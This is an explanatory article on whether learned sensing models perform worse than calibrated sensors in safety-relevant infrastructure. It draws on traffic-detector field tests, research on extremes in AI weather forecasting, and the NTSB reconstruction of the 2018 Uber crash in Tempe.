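# When learned sensing models do worse than simple calibrated sensors in safety-relevant infrastructure

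## Measuring a quantity and inferring it with a trained model

A sensor turns a condition in the world into a reading that a person or machine can act on. Traffic signals must detect waiting cars, windscreen wipers must start when it rains, and water plants control their pumps using readings of level, pressure and flow. For most of the twentieth century, engineers handled such tasks with instruments built around a single physical effect. A second approach has since spread through roads, vehicles, public venues and utilities. A camera or another general-purpose device collects a rich signal, and software fitted to past examples uses it to infer whether a car, rain or, at a school entrance, a weapon is present.

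An older, calibrated sensor relies on a known physical effect and has been checked against a reference, so users know its error within stated conditions. A newer, learned sensing model, usually a neural network, is trained on examples to infer a quantity from images or other signals. Both can be wrong, but their accuracy has different sources, which affects how well anyone can predict when errors will occur.

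### A wire in the road

For decades the most widely used traffic detector has been the inductive loop, a few turns of insulated wire in a slot sawn into the pavement. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Detector Handbook* (2006) explains how it detects a vehicle. An electronics unit in a roadside cabinet drives an alternating current through the wire, creating a magnetic field around it. When a car passes over the loop, the field induces circulating currents, called eddy currents, in the metal of the car's underside. These currents produce an opposing field, which weakens the total field and lowers the loop's inductance, a measure of how much magnetic field a given current produces. The iron in the engine raises the inductance slightly, but the eddy currents have a larger effect.

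The loop is part of an oscillating circuit whose frequency is f = 1/(2π√(LC)), where L is the inductance and C the capacitance. Frequency is inversely proportional to the square root of inductance, so a small percentage fall in inductance raises the frequency by half that percentage. The electronics unit counts the oscillations, compares the count with one stored when the loop was empty, and switches its output to "vehicle present" when the difference passes a preset threshold.

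Anyone can check the physics of a loop detector with a foot of wire bent into a ring about four inches across. The loop doesn't respond when the ring is swept over it with the ends apart, but it registers a vehicle when the ends touch. The amount of metal is the same both times, so the loop must be responding to a closed path in which current can flow. Knowing this, engineers can work out where a loop will perform badly. Its sensitivity falls off as the square of the distance to the vehicle's underside, which makes high-bed trucks hard to detect, and steel mesh under the pavement weakens the signal by an amount plotted in the handbook.

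Physics gives the form of the relation, and calibration determines the numbers in it. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, defines calibration as two steps carried out under specified conditions. The first establishes how an instrument's indications relate to the values that measurement standards provide, with the uncertainty of each. The second uses that relation to get a measurement result from an indication.

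Loops have something close to this in a 2003 standard from NEMA, the US electrical manufacturers' association, reprinted in the Federal Highway Administration's *Appendix J. NEMA Detector Standards Excerpts*. The standard describes a test loop, six feet square with three turns of wire and 100 feet of cable, and sorts vehicles by the minimum fall in inductance they cause at its centre: 0.13 percent for a small motorcycle, 0.32 percent for a large one and 3.2 percent for a car. If the loop circuit oscillates 50,000 times a second, the car adds about 800 oscillations a second and the small motorcycle about 33. A conforming unit must be able to respond to the small motorcycle within a tenth of a second. If the wire breaks, the output must switch to "vehicle present", which wastes some green light but does not leave a driver waiting at a permanent red.

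The loop can still make errors. Temperature and moisture also shift the frequency, so the electronics unit keeps adjusting its empty-road reference to follow slow changes. If a car breaks down on the loop, the unit eventually adjusts to it too and stops detecting it. NEMA requires the unit to keep registering the car for at least three minutes, and most units do so for up to ten, according to the Federal Highway Administration. Accuracy also depends heavily on installation and upkeep. The National Academies' *Leveraging Existing Traffic Signal Assets to Obtain Quality Traffic Counts* (2025), a guide for US road agencies, reports errors of 4.0 to 45.5 percent in vehicle counts from installed loops.

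### A camera doing the same job

*Video Detector* (Şen, Gümüşkaya and Pazar, 2026) presents a camera system, deployed in Istanbul, as a replacement for loops. A neural network draws a box around each object in each video frame and classifies the object. A tracking filter links the boxes from one frame to the next. An operator has marked "virtual loops" on the picture, and when a tracked vehicle passes over one, the software sends the signal controller a presence signal, as a loop's electronics unit would.

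The network learns to link a pattern of pixels to the word "car" from labels that people supply, not from a law of physics. For the later versions of the system, which analyse recorded video, annotators marked 275,530 objects in 82,700 images, and training adjusted the network to match their boxes and classes as closely as possible. Cars account for 185,644 of the labels and bicycles for 328. The developers enlarged the rare classes with altered copies of existing pictures, which adds variety in brightness and noise but no new bicycles. The version that controls signals in real time was trained on 62,000 samples in six classes, which do not include bicycles.

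That version reached 86.8 percent accuracy in testing, and the best of the later ones reached 90 percent. Accuracy here means the share of boxes that the network placed and classified correctly, not the share of waiting drivers who would get a green light. The later versions were tested on a twentieth of the same collection that supplied their training pictures. Şen and colleagues do not report any counts made alongside a working loop, and they leave evaluation across different junctions to future work. Their system does provide a wider range of outputs than loops (queue lengths, turning movements, vehicle types) without cutting into the road, and they estimate its five-year cost at €1,200 to €1,800 per intersection, against €3,000 to €6,000 for loops.

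The Indiana Department of Transportation's *Procedure for Evaluating Vehicle Detection Performance* (2015) requires different evidence for different detectors when a manufacturer changes the software. The vendor of a loop amplifier has to supply results from a calibrated loop analyser, a bench instrument. The vendor of any other kind of detector has to film it at work for 24 continuous hours, for two hours of sun with long shadows, and for two hours at night on wet pavement. A known electrical input can stand in for traffic when testing a loop, but nobody has an equivalent input for a camera, so someone has to watch it work under conditions that might cause errors.

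The difference between measuring and inferring is still one of degree. Radar units and walk-through metal detectors filter and threshold their raw signals, a modern loop unit is a small digital processor, and many current instruments contain a trained part between the sensing element and the display. Both devices at the junction also rely on a proxy, something observed in place of the quantity of interest because the two usually occur together. The loop's proxy for a vehicle is a conducting path, which a carbon-fibre bicycle may not provide. The network's proxy is whatever visual regularities helped it match the labels. No engineer chose these regularities, and engineers have to run trials to list the cases in which they fail.

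For that reason, learned models are especially exposed to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which it is used. A higher camera mast at a new junction is one such difference, and the first snow is another. A calibrated sensor can also end up outside its specified conditions, but the user can at least check the specification for those limits.

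### When the better average hides the worse device

A yes-or-no detector can fail to report something that is there (a missed detection) or report something that is not (a false alarm). These errors seldom do equal harm. In a 24-hour period, Indiana's procedure allows no missed vehicles while the signal is red or amber, up to ten while it is green, and up to twenty false alarms. A driver missed on red may wait indefinitely, whereas a false alarm delays other drivers by a few seconds.

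Bias and root mean square error (RMSE) are two common summaries of the error in a device that reports a number. Bias is the average signed error, so errors in the same direction add up and random scatter cancels out. RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, in the units of the measurement. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, but if they are rare, RMSE may still be low for a device that is usually accurate and occasionally very wrong.

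In an invented example, an underpass sometimes floods, and a barrier should close when the water reaches 30 cm. Over 1,000 hours, the road is dry or nearly dry for 980 hours and covered by 40 cm of water for the other 20. A pressure gauge is always off by 4 cm, too high as often as too low. A camera model is off by 1 cm in ordinary hours, also too high as often as too low, but its training images included hardly any floods, and it reads 20 cm too low in every flood hour.

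| | Pressure gauge | Camera model |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE, 980 ordinary hours | 4 cm | 1 cm |
| RMSE, 20 flood hours | 4 cm | 20 cm |
| RMSE, all hours | 4.0 cm | 3.0 cm |
| Bias, all hours | 0 cm | −0.4 cm |
| Flood hours with the barrier open | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The camera's overall RMSE is √((980 × 1² + 20 × 20²)/1,000), or 3.0 cm, a quarter lower than the gauge's. Its overall bias looks negligible. It also puts the barrier in the right position in 98 percent of hours, but a barrier stuck open would do the same. With these error sizes, the camera has the lower RMSE at any site that is flooded less than about 3.8 percent of the time, which includes most sites that need a reliable flood barrier.

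Weather forecasters have been debating a real case of this problem in AI models, which are scored the same way as learned sensors although they predict rather than sense. *Beyond the record* (2026) summarises a 2026 study in which Zhang and colleagues found that AI weather models with strong overall results underestimated how often the weather would break records, and by how much. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, trace the underestimated extremes to the training target. The single forecast that minimises expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes. If there is a 90% chance of 30°C and a 10% chance of 40°C, that forecast is 31°C, which will not trigger a heat warning.

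This is a property of the training target, which developers can change. When Wessel and colleagues tested AI models that output a range of possible temperatures, the models beat the leading European physics-based system on record heat as well. Between 39 and 45 percent of the records were above every forecast in the physics-based set, compared with 9 to 17 percent for the better AI model. Good average performance is therefore a reason to test a learned model in rare conditions, but it doesn't prove that the model will fail in them.

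### What a fair comparison needs

The first requirement, and the easiest to meet, is that both devices operate at the same place and time, so that they are exposed to the same traffic and rain.

Someone also has to establish the truth independently of both devices. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that AI weather models train on reconstructions of past weather, and that scoring them against the same reconstructions gives them an unfair advantage. A similar mistake at a junction would be to score the network against video that it had pre-labelled.

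The baseline, the simpler method against which a new one is compared, has to be properly tuned. The physics-based forecasts that missed around four records in ten were uncorrected. After a routine statistical correction of the kind weather services apply, they missed between 9 and 16 percent, level with the AI models, although the AI models still did better on scores that judge the whole forecast. Similarly, comparing any camera with a loop that has a cracked seal or a badly set threshold would make the camera look better than it is.

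Tests should cover the conditions in which the system will be used, including the awkward ones, and should report misses and false alarms separately. Biegert and colleagues ran three AI models and one physics-based model on identical cases and found that the ranking depended on the score. The physics-based model tended to win when they scored only the occasions when a record was broken. A known defect of that method is that it ignores false alarms, so it rewards a forecaster who predicts a record every day. The AI models generally did better on scores that count both kinds of error, but one of these scores penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. A safety function could easily need the opposite weighting. Whoever runs the test should decide how to weight the two errors before seeing the results.

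Side-by-side field tests can meet all of these requirements, and they are the best evidence on whether a learned model does worse than a simpler sensor. Public benchmarks come next, because they give every method the same data and let others repeat the work. However, the data may be simulated or cleaner than the site's, and the quality of the baseline depends on how much effort someone put into it. Crash reconstructions rank third on this question, because investigators cannot derive an error rate from a single event that was chosen for its bad outcome, though they often show how a failure unfolded, second by second, better than any test does. Regulators' allegations rank last, because a complaint sets out what an agency believes it could prove, and if the company settles, a court may never examine the evidence.

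## Loop detectors and cameras at traffic signals

Most traffic signals in the United States respond to demand, using detectors connected to a controller, the computer in the roadside cabinet. While a light is red, detecting a vehicle places a call, which puts that lane in line for a green. Without a call, the controller can skip the lane and continue serving the other roads. While a light is green, the controller uses the detector to time the gaps between cars, and ends the green once a gap is long enough to suggest that the queue has cleared. Some approaches have a second set of detectors a few hundred feet back. These help the controller avoid showing amber to drivers in the dilemma zone, where they are too close to stop comfortably and too far away to get through.

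Medina, Benekohal and Chitturi (2009) tested cameras for the state of Illinois and distinguished four call errors in *Evaluation of Video Detection Systems Volume 4*. In a missed call, the detector never registers an arriving vehicle. In a dropped call, the detector registers the vehicle but the call ends while the driver is still waiting. A false call requests a green for an empty lane, and a stuck-on call continues after the vehicle that caused it has left.

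Missed and dropped calls matter most when traffic is light. On a busy road, the next car usually triggers a call, and the whole queue gets the green. On a side road at four in the morning, there may be no next car, and the controller won't change the lights without a call. The driver can wait indefinitely, back up and try again, or run the red. The Illinois researchers therefore treat missed and dropped calls as a safety problem, and false and stuck-on calls mainly as a source of delay.

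### Why Indiana stopped installing cameras

*Evaluation of Selected Video Detection Systems at Signalized Intersections* (Grenard, Bullock and Tarko, 2001), a Purdue University study for Indiana, compared two video systems with loop detectors at a junction in West Lafayette. The video systems had their worst problems at night. By day, the cameras responded to cars over an average of 23.7 feet of road. At night, this increased to 67.7 feet because light from the headlamps reached the detection zone before the car did.

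A car at 30 miles an hour takes one second to cover the extra 44 feet, so each gap between cars appears a second shorter than it is. Rhodes, Jennings and Bullock (2006) explain in *Impact of Camera and Lighting Position on Video Detection Precision* that cars passing two seconds apart amount to 1,800 an hour, compared with 1,200 at three seconds apart. A one-second error can therefore keep a light green after traffic has thinned out.

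Grenard and colleagues judged the longer zone wasteful but negligible for safety. They also found that cameras dropped calls. At night on an unlit approach, a camera detects little of a car except its headlights. If the driver stops with the front of the car over the stop line, the headlights leave the detection zone and the camera drops the call. A loop normally keeps the call because the back of the car is still near the wire. Extending the camera's zone past the line helps, but left-turning cars and pedestrians can then trigger it. Lighting the junction also helps.

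For new installations, Grenard and colleagues recommended a test at a quiet hour, such as 4am. One person drives up to the stop line and moves slowly forward, while another at the signal cabinet radios when the detector stops registering the car. They also advised against using cameras for dilemma zone detection.

Indiana suspended the deployment of video detection after that report. Manufacturers responded in 2002 with advice on where to put the cameras, and the researchers set up new test junctions that included the recommended positions. *Vendor Comparison of Video Detection Systems* (Rhodes, Smaglik and Bullock, 2006) compared three commercial systems, Autoscope, Peek and Iteris, with loops at one of these junctions, in Noblesville. The three cameras hung 40 feet above the road. A representative of each manufacturer installed and tuned its system, with instructions to match the loops'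 detection zones as closely as possible.

The researchers logged every detector for 24 hours on 2 May 2005 and again on 21 September. They listed each disagreement between a camera and a loop that lasted more than five seconds, then watched the recording to see which device was wrong.

| | Missed calls, May | Missed calls, September | False calls, May | False calls, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
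| Autoscope | 14 | 23 | 110 or 146 | 159 |
| Peek | 46 | 147 | 66 | 117 |
| Iteris | 9 | 99 | 16 | 110 |
| Loops | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Rhodes and colleagues give two different totals for Autoscope's false calls in May. The loops missed one call, when a driver in the right-turn lane decided at the last moment to go straight and waited out the red on a painted triangle with no loop. All three cameras held that call. The loops also made one false call, when one stayed on for about eight seconds after a car had left.

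About 95 percent of the cameras' missed calls came while the light was red. Nearly a third of all the misses, 106 of 338, involved drivers turning right who had pulled well past the line. Those misses are less serious, since such drivers can often turn on red anyway. Indiana's 2015 procedure allows no misses on red, so by these counts every camera would have failed it on both days. Under a strict reading of the procedure, the loops would have failed it in May because of the car on the painted triangle.

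All three cameras did worse in September than in May, and nobody had recalibrated them between the two tests. Iteris, which had made the fewest errors in May, missed eleven times as many vehicles in September. Peek's misses tripled even though the company had added an infrared unit. Rhodes and colleagues could not identify another cause and concluded that the cameras needed recalibration after only four months. Two days at one junction are weak evidence for that conclusion, since the light and the traffic also change between May and September.

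The method favours loops in one respect, because the cameras were judged against the loops' detection zone, where a car with only its rear end over the wire counted as present. The comparison also relied on disagreements between the devices, so it would not have revealed a cyclist whom both missed. Neither limitation comes close to explaining why the cameras missed 338 calls and the loops missed one. Rhodes and colleagues called the cameras' performance unacceptable and said it justified the state's moratorium.

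### Snow, fog, rain and wind

The Illinois researchers tested later versions of the same three brands at a junction in Rantoul. They put three loops at the stop line and three more about 250 feet upstream, and the manufacturers or their distributors set up the cameras to cover the same places. The companies then had two chances to adjust the cameras' settings after seeing how the cameras had performed. Software compared the detectors 20 times a second, and a person checked every apparent error on video. Medina and colleagues observed no errors by the loops.

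The table gives each camera's false calls at the stop line as a share of all the calls it placed there, and Peek's missed vehicles as a share of the vehicles the loops registered.

| | False, Autoscope | False, Peek | False, Iteris | Missed, Peek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy noon | 3.5% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Rain by day | 11.7% | 9.5% | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| Dense fog by day | 8.4% | 5.7% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
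| Snow by day | 88.4% | 91.1% | 64.2% | 1.6% |
| Calm, dry night | 29.5% | 8.5% | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| Rain at night | 39.9% | 24.0% | 47.1% | 5.6% |
| Snow at night | 65.0% | 83.2% | 67.6% | 2.3% |

Autoscope and Iteris missed almost no vehicles at the stop line in any weather. Peek's misses on calm nights were all in one lane, where it missed 19 percent of vehicles. All three systems did worse at the upstream zones, farther back from the stop line, where they missed 14 to 40 percent of vehicles in dense fog and 7 to 23 percent in daytime snow.

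These cameras detect changes in groups of pixels against a still background. Tyre tracks through snow leave sharp black and white edges, and when wind shakes the camera, those edges move across the detection zone as a vehicle would, so one gust can produce many false calls. At night, false calls were most common when it was windy and snow partly covered the road. During nine hours of daytime snow, Peek placed 7,998 calls at the stop line, while the loops registered 553. The number of wasted greens must have been far smaller than the number of false calls, because many calls can fall within a single red.

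Rain caused false calls because the wet road reflected headlights from cars in the next lane into detection zones with no car in them. At night, signals facing the other way also caused false calls when they changed colour, because their reflections changed too. But headlights sometimes improved detection. Iteris missed 36 vehicles at the upstream zones on cloudy days and none in daytime rain, when most vehicles had their lights on and stood out better against the road.

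Fog removes contrast, and the products were designed to handle this differently. When the picture became too poor, Iteris and Autoscope switched to a fail-safe mode and placed constant calls, much as a loop unit does when its wire breaks. Every lane then gets a green whether it needs one or not, which slows traffic but leaves nobody stranded. Iteris was in this mode for more than three of the roughly four hours of dense fog. Peek had no such mode, and it missed 24 of the 174 vehicles in the lane for through and right-turning traffic.

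A camera on a mast looks along the road at an angle, so a tall truck's image extends into the next lane. When the sun is low, the truck's shadow can also reach that lane. In Indiana's September test, shadows or occlusion from the neighbouring lane accounted for 62 of Peek's 96 false calls in the left-turn lane and 60 of Autoscope's 109. A truck on the cross street can also block the camera's view of a waiting car long enough for the system to drop the call, which the Indiana researchers nicknamed the "truck wipe".

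### Radar and thermal cameras in Idaho

Radar ought to avoid much of this, since it sends out its own microwaves and times their return. Thermal cameras, which measure heat, should at least be indifferent to shadows and glare. Zender (2016), in *Evaluation of Vehicle Detection Systems for Traffic Signal System Operations*, tested four video systems, one radar, one thermal camera and two hybrids of video and radar on a highway through Moscow, Idaho. The loops served as the reference, so they have no score of their own. These are the results for the through lanes, as shares of the loops' detections, averaged by type of device:

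| | Missed, day | Missed, night | False, day | False, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 2.4% | 3.2% | 4.2% | 17.8% |
| Radar | 0.0% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Thermal | 0.0% | 2.0% | 5.4% | 21.9% |
| Hybrid | 2.2% | 2.1% | 4.8% | 13.2% |

The radar unit had by far the fewest false calls at night, but it missed about as many vehicles as the video systems. The thermal result is puzzling, because headlights should not bother a thermal camera. In an earlier test that Zender cites, Grossman and colleagues found virtually no difference between day and night for two thermal systems. They also found that neither these systems nor a video system missed any vehicle for more than ten seconds in a day, a much better result for cameras than Indiana's. The Idaho test included only one radar and one thermal product, so its results are better evidence about those products than about the technologies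 in general.

Weather made less difference in Idaho than in Illinois. False calls by the video systems in the through lanes rose from 5.2 percent in good conditions to 12.4 percent in snow. The Illinois percentages use a different denominator; on Idaho's scale, Peek's daytime snow figure would be about 1,300 percent. The newer cameras may have been better, but Zender had only three hours of snow data, all from one day, with 182 vehicles in the through lanes and 36 in the left-turn lane. Snow also affected radar in a separate study by Medina and colleagues, which Zender also summarises, with false detections reaching 56 percent.

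Nearly every device made many more false calls in the left-turn lane in Idaho. Zender attributes most of them to drivers from the side street who cut the corner across the empty lane. The figures for this lane are hard to interpret because the radar's false-call rate is zero both by day and by night, but 11 percent in "favorable" conditions, a category that combines daytime and nighttime hours.

### What these tests can say about neural networks

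The cameras in these tests used image processing with hand-written rules for what counted as a vehicle, and some of the errors follow directly from those rules. For example, some systems ignored anything that moved the wrong way through a detection zone, to avoid reacting to traffic leaving the junction. They could therefore miss a driver who overshot the stop line and reversed back, as both the Peek and Iteris systems did in Indiana. Zender's account of the 2015 video products, which follow a vehicle through the picture or watch a patch of road for changes, also fits hand-written rules. The error rates describe these older systems and are not evidence of how often a neural network would fail at the same junctions.

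Some of these causes also affect a neural network, because it works from the same kind of picture. No software can find a car in an image where a truck hides it, although tracking can preserve the call if the car was visible a moment before. Training also can't restore information lost to dense fog. Other errors came from misinterpreting pictures that contained enough information. Pools of light on wet asphalt and the edges of tyre tracks don't look much like cars, so a network trained on enough labelled pictures of wet nights and snowy roads could learn to ignore both. A field test is needed to show whether the networks now on sale have learned to do so.

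Recent work only partly shows how newer detectors compare with loops. Minnesota tested high-definition cameras and radar at six junctions in and around Minneapolis and St Paul. Minnesota Transportation Research's August 2024 summary, *Using Alternative Technologies to Detect Vehicles at Signalized Intersections*, reports that no system clearly outperformed the others in all weather. Traffic staff complained of glare, and of snow, ice and dirt on the lenses, which would degrade the input to any software. The summary compares the new devices with one another but gives no error counts against loops. The project's entry in TRB's research database, *Performance Evaluation of Different Detection Technologies for Signalized Intersections in Minnesota*, states that the performance of a well-placed loop "has yet to be matched by any other method", but it does so as background to the study, before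 any results.

In the 2025 National Academies guide, the vehicle-counting errors of video systems, some of which use machine learning, ranged from 1.4 to 33.7 percent, depending on the vendor, the model and the junction. That is no worse than the guide's range for loops. However, counting error doesn't measure how reliably a system holds a call, which means keeping a waiting vehicle's request for a green light active. A system that merges two cars travelling close together makes a counting error, but both drivers still get a green light. Losing one waiting car at 4 a.m. barely affects the counting error, even though it can leave the driver stuck at a red light.

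The Istanbul system that Şen and colleagues described in 2026 uses neural networks and controls real traffic signals. Its developers show example pictures of it working at night, in rain and in snow, but give no separate error rates for those conditions. They also explain that the network at the junctions dates from an early phase of the project. Better networks have appeared since, but regulatory and operational constraints on updating traffic controllers have prevented a replacement. Advances in computer vision may therefore take years to reach working junctions.

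The Indiana test was more rigorous than anything in the Minnesota summary, the National Academies guide or the Istanbul paper. A camera and a working loop covered the same lane, and a person used video to check each long disagreement between them. Together, these sources don't show whether a current neural detector would match a loop at the stop line, or how far short it would fall.

### The case for cameras

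Road agencies have good reasons to want alternatives to loops. To install one in an existing road, a crew has to close the lane and saw into the surface, which puts workers next to traffic and can weaken the pavement. Loops may be impossible to fit on a bridge deck or in decorative brick. Roadworks and cracking pavement can break the wire, and crews have to install new loops after resurfacing. A loop installed properly when the road is built can last for decades, so these problems mostly affect retrofits and repairs.

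Cameras avoid most of the digging. If roadworks shift the lanes, an operator can redraw the detection zones on a screen, and control-room staff can use the same picture to monitor traffic. In Minnesota's estimate for a sample junction, loops cost about one and a half times as much to install as cameras or radar, and the Istanbul developers claim a larger saving over five years. However, Minnesota Transportation Research adds that cleaning and adjusting the cameras can be a significant cost over their service life. iMOVE Australia's *technology to enhance signalised intersection traffic operations*, a review that draws on practitioners and vendors, concludes that inconsistent performance compared with loops has limited the spread of the alternatives.

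The strongest argument for cameras is that they can detect people whom loops miss. A loop in a traffic lane cannot detect a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, and it may not respond to a bicycle or a small motorcycle. Missing a cyclist who is alone at a red light is the same failure as missing a car. The Minnesota summary also includes electric cars among the vehicles loops may miss, on the grounds that loops detect large steel objects. That explanation is doubtful, since aluminium bodies also conduct electricity.

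Cameras can detect pedestrians and cyclists, but so far their accuracy varies widely. The National Academies found errors of 3.6 to 93.7 percent when video systems counted pedestrians and cyclists, and most of the systems counted too few. Across all the junctions, a system would typically have counted about 72 people in an hour when 100 had passed. According to their guide, people are harder to count because they are smaller than cars and move less predictably and in groups, and because agencies usually aim the cameras at the traffic lanes. The Istanbul network has no class for bicycles, but it may still register a cyclist as a person or a motorcycle.

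## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and the factory braking system that was switched off

When a detector at a junction fails to recognise a cyclist, the cyclist usually just has to wait, but a self-driving car that fails to recognise someone on the road and predict their path in time can hit them. This happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk.

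The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90, a production SUV to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and an experimental driving system. It also had Volvo's factory automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it predicts a collision. Uber had set the AEB to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. In its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), it gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road. The report also contains most of the evidence on whether the simpler factory system would have done better than the system that replaced it.

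### What the car detected

Uber's system relied mainly on cameras, radar and lidar, which works like radar but uses laser pulses. The radar and lidar were similar to simple calibrated sensors. They had a scheduled recalibration five days before the crash, and the system logged no sensor faults during the trip.

Software then combined the signals and classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. According to the NTSB timeline, it first classified the woman from radar data and after that from lidar data.

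| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
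| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

She was about 350 feet away, walking across the left-turn lanes, when the car first detected her. It had slowed by a few miles an hour before it hit her at 39 mph, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

### Why each new classification erased her movement

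According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the investigation, the software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and a "goal" that depended on its class. The tracking history was the list of places where the sensors had already located the object. The usual goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was to continue along that lane.

Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it stopped using her tracking history and treated her as a new object. Speed and direction can't be calculated from a single position, so the software usually predicted that she would stay where she was. It also assigned no goal to objects it classed as "other" and ignored them unless they were already in the car's path.

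If a classification lasted a few tenths of a second, the software began to build a new history. It did so at 3.9 seconds, after classifying her as a vehicle twice in a row, and again at 2.5 seconds, after classifying her as a bicycle twice. Both times it predicted that she would travel along the left lane with the traffic, although she was walking across it. The goal attached to the class evidently outweighed the short history, so keeping the earlier history might not have been enough without changing the goals too.

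Uber's software did not include crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals it could assign to pedestrians. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured velocity, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

Yet the lidar had located the pedestrian repeatedly in the four seconds before the system recognised an emergency. Two positions and the time between them are enough to estimate an object's speed and direction, whatever it is. Classification is still useful because a person standing at the kerb, unlike a parked car, may step into the road. Uber's mistake was to have the system use an object's measured movement only if its classification stayed the same.

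The unstable classifications were a perception failure, but discarding the earlier positions was a design choice, which limits what the crash can show about learned models. The NTSB mentions machine learning in the development of automated driving but does not describe how Uber's classifier worked or was trained. Programmers seem to have written the rule about tracking history, and it would have done the same damage whatever caused the classification error.

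The situation was foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and their training included motorised dummies that crossed in front of the car.

### One second without braking

1.5 seconds before impact, the software placed the woman partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds, it predicted that she would be fully in the lane, which ruled out the steering plan, and it detected an emergency.

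Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the system suppressed its planned braking for one second, during which it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The system didn't alert the operator when the second began.

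The car would then brake if braking within those limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the woman when the suppression began. Under Uber's limits, the brakes would have needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum permitted force. A rough calculation suggests that if braking had begun at once, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. Removing the delay would have made the collision less violent, but most of the time needed to stop had already passed. The NTSB calculated that a driver braking as hard as the car allowed could have stopped in time by starting two seconds before impact.

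The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* (2018) had given a simpler account, relaying Uber's explanation that it disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". That explanation concerned the braking in Uber's own system, and the company had separate reasons for switching off Volvo's.

### Volvo's system and the reasons for disabling it

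Volvo's collision-avoidance system, City Safety, used a camera and a radar to detect vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. If it predicted a collision, it warned the driver, and if the driver did not respond, it braked. According to the NTSB, it could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians and cyclists at speeds up to 43 mph. It could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist.

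City Safety worked normally when a person drove the test car. Volvo had given Uber access to turn the system off automatically in autonomous mode, and both companies gave investigators the same two reasons for doing so. The Volvo and Uber radars operated on the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent braking commands at once.

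These were real engineering problems, but the NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing its full capabilities. Uber's system could brake at up to 0.71 g, while the car could reach about 0.92 g on that road, and the system would brake hard only if this could prevent a collision altogether.

### Volvo's simulation

After the crash, Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded. Its engineers took the car's recorded position and speed and created 20 versions of the woman's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on video of the crash. In the simulation, the system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

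Success in 17 of the 20 versions doesn't mean that City Safety had an 85 percent chance of preventing the crash, because the versions covered a range of possible movements and the NTSB does not say how likely each one was. In the 17 successes, the car slowed enough for the woman to walk clear of it. That result depends on her continuing in a straight line at a constant speed, as the model assumed. Video shows that she looked over her shoulder towards the car about a second before it hit her, and a person who notices a car may stop or hurry.

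A more serious limitation is that Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors and therefore successful recognition. Uber's system failed because its software did not recognise what was in the road, and City Safety also needed to recognise people. *Detecting cyclists and pedestrians with City Safety*, a page from Volvo Cars' XC90 owner's manual, says that the system needs clear information about a person's head, arms, shoulders and legs, and contrast with the background, and that it can detect pedestrians in darkness with the help of the headlights. Another page, *Camera and radar sensor's field of vision*, warns that braking may come late or not at all if conditions prevent correct detection.

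The woman wore a dark coat and jeans at night, and the bicycle beside her had no reflectors on its wheels. In the recordings from Uber's forward cameras, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. In the simulation, City Safety identified her half a second earlier, at 164 feet. Volvo's camera may have performed better than those recordings suggest, and NTSB investigators found the street considerably brighter than it looks on the video. Still, the comparison gives more reason to doubt the simulated warning than the braking, which began later.

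The simulation is also hard to reconcile with City Safety's stated limits. At 1.4 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at about 43.6 mph, slightly above the system's 43 mph ceiling for pedestrians. To hit the woman at under 10 mph, the car would have had to slow by more than 33 mph, although slowing for the planned turn would have accounted for some of that. The NTSB gives both sets of figures without explaining how they fit together.

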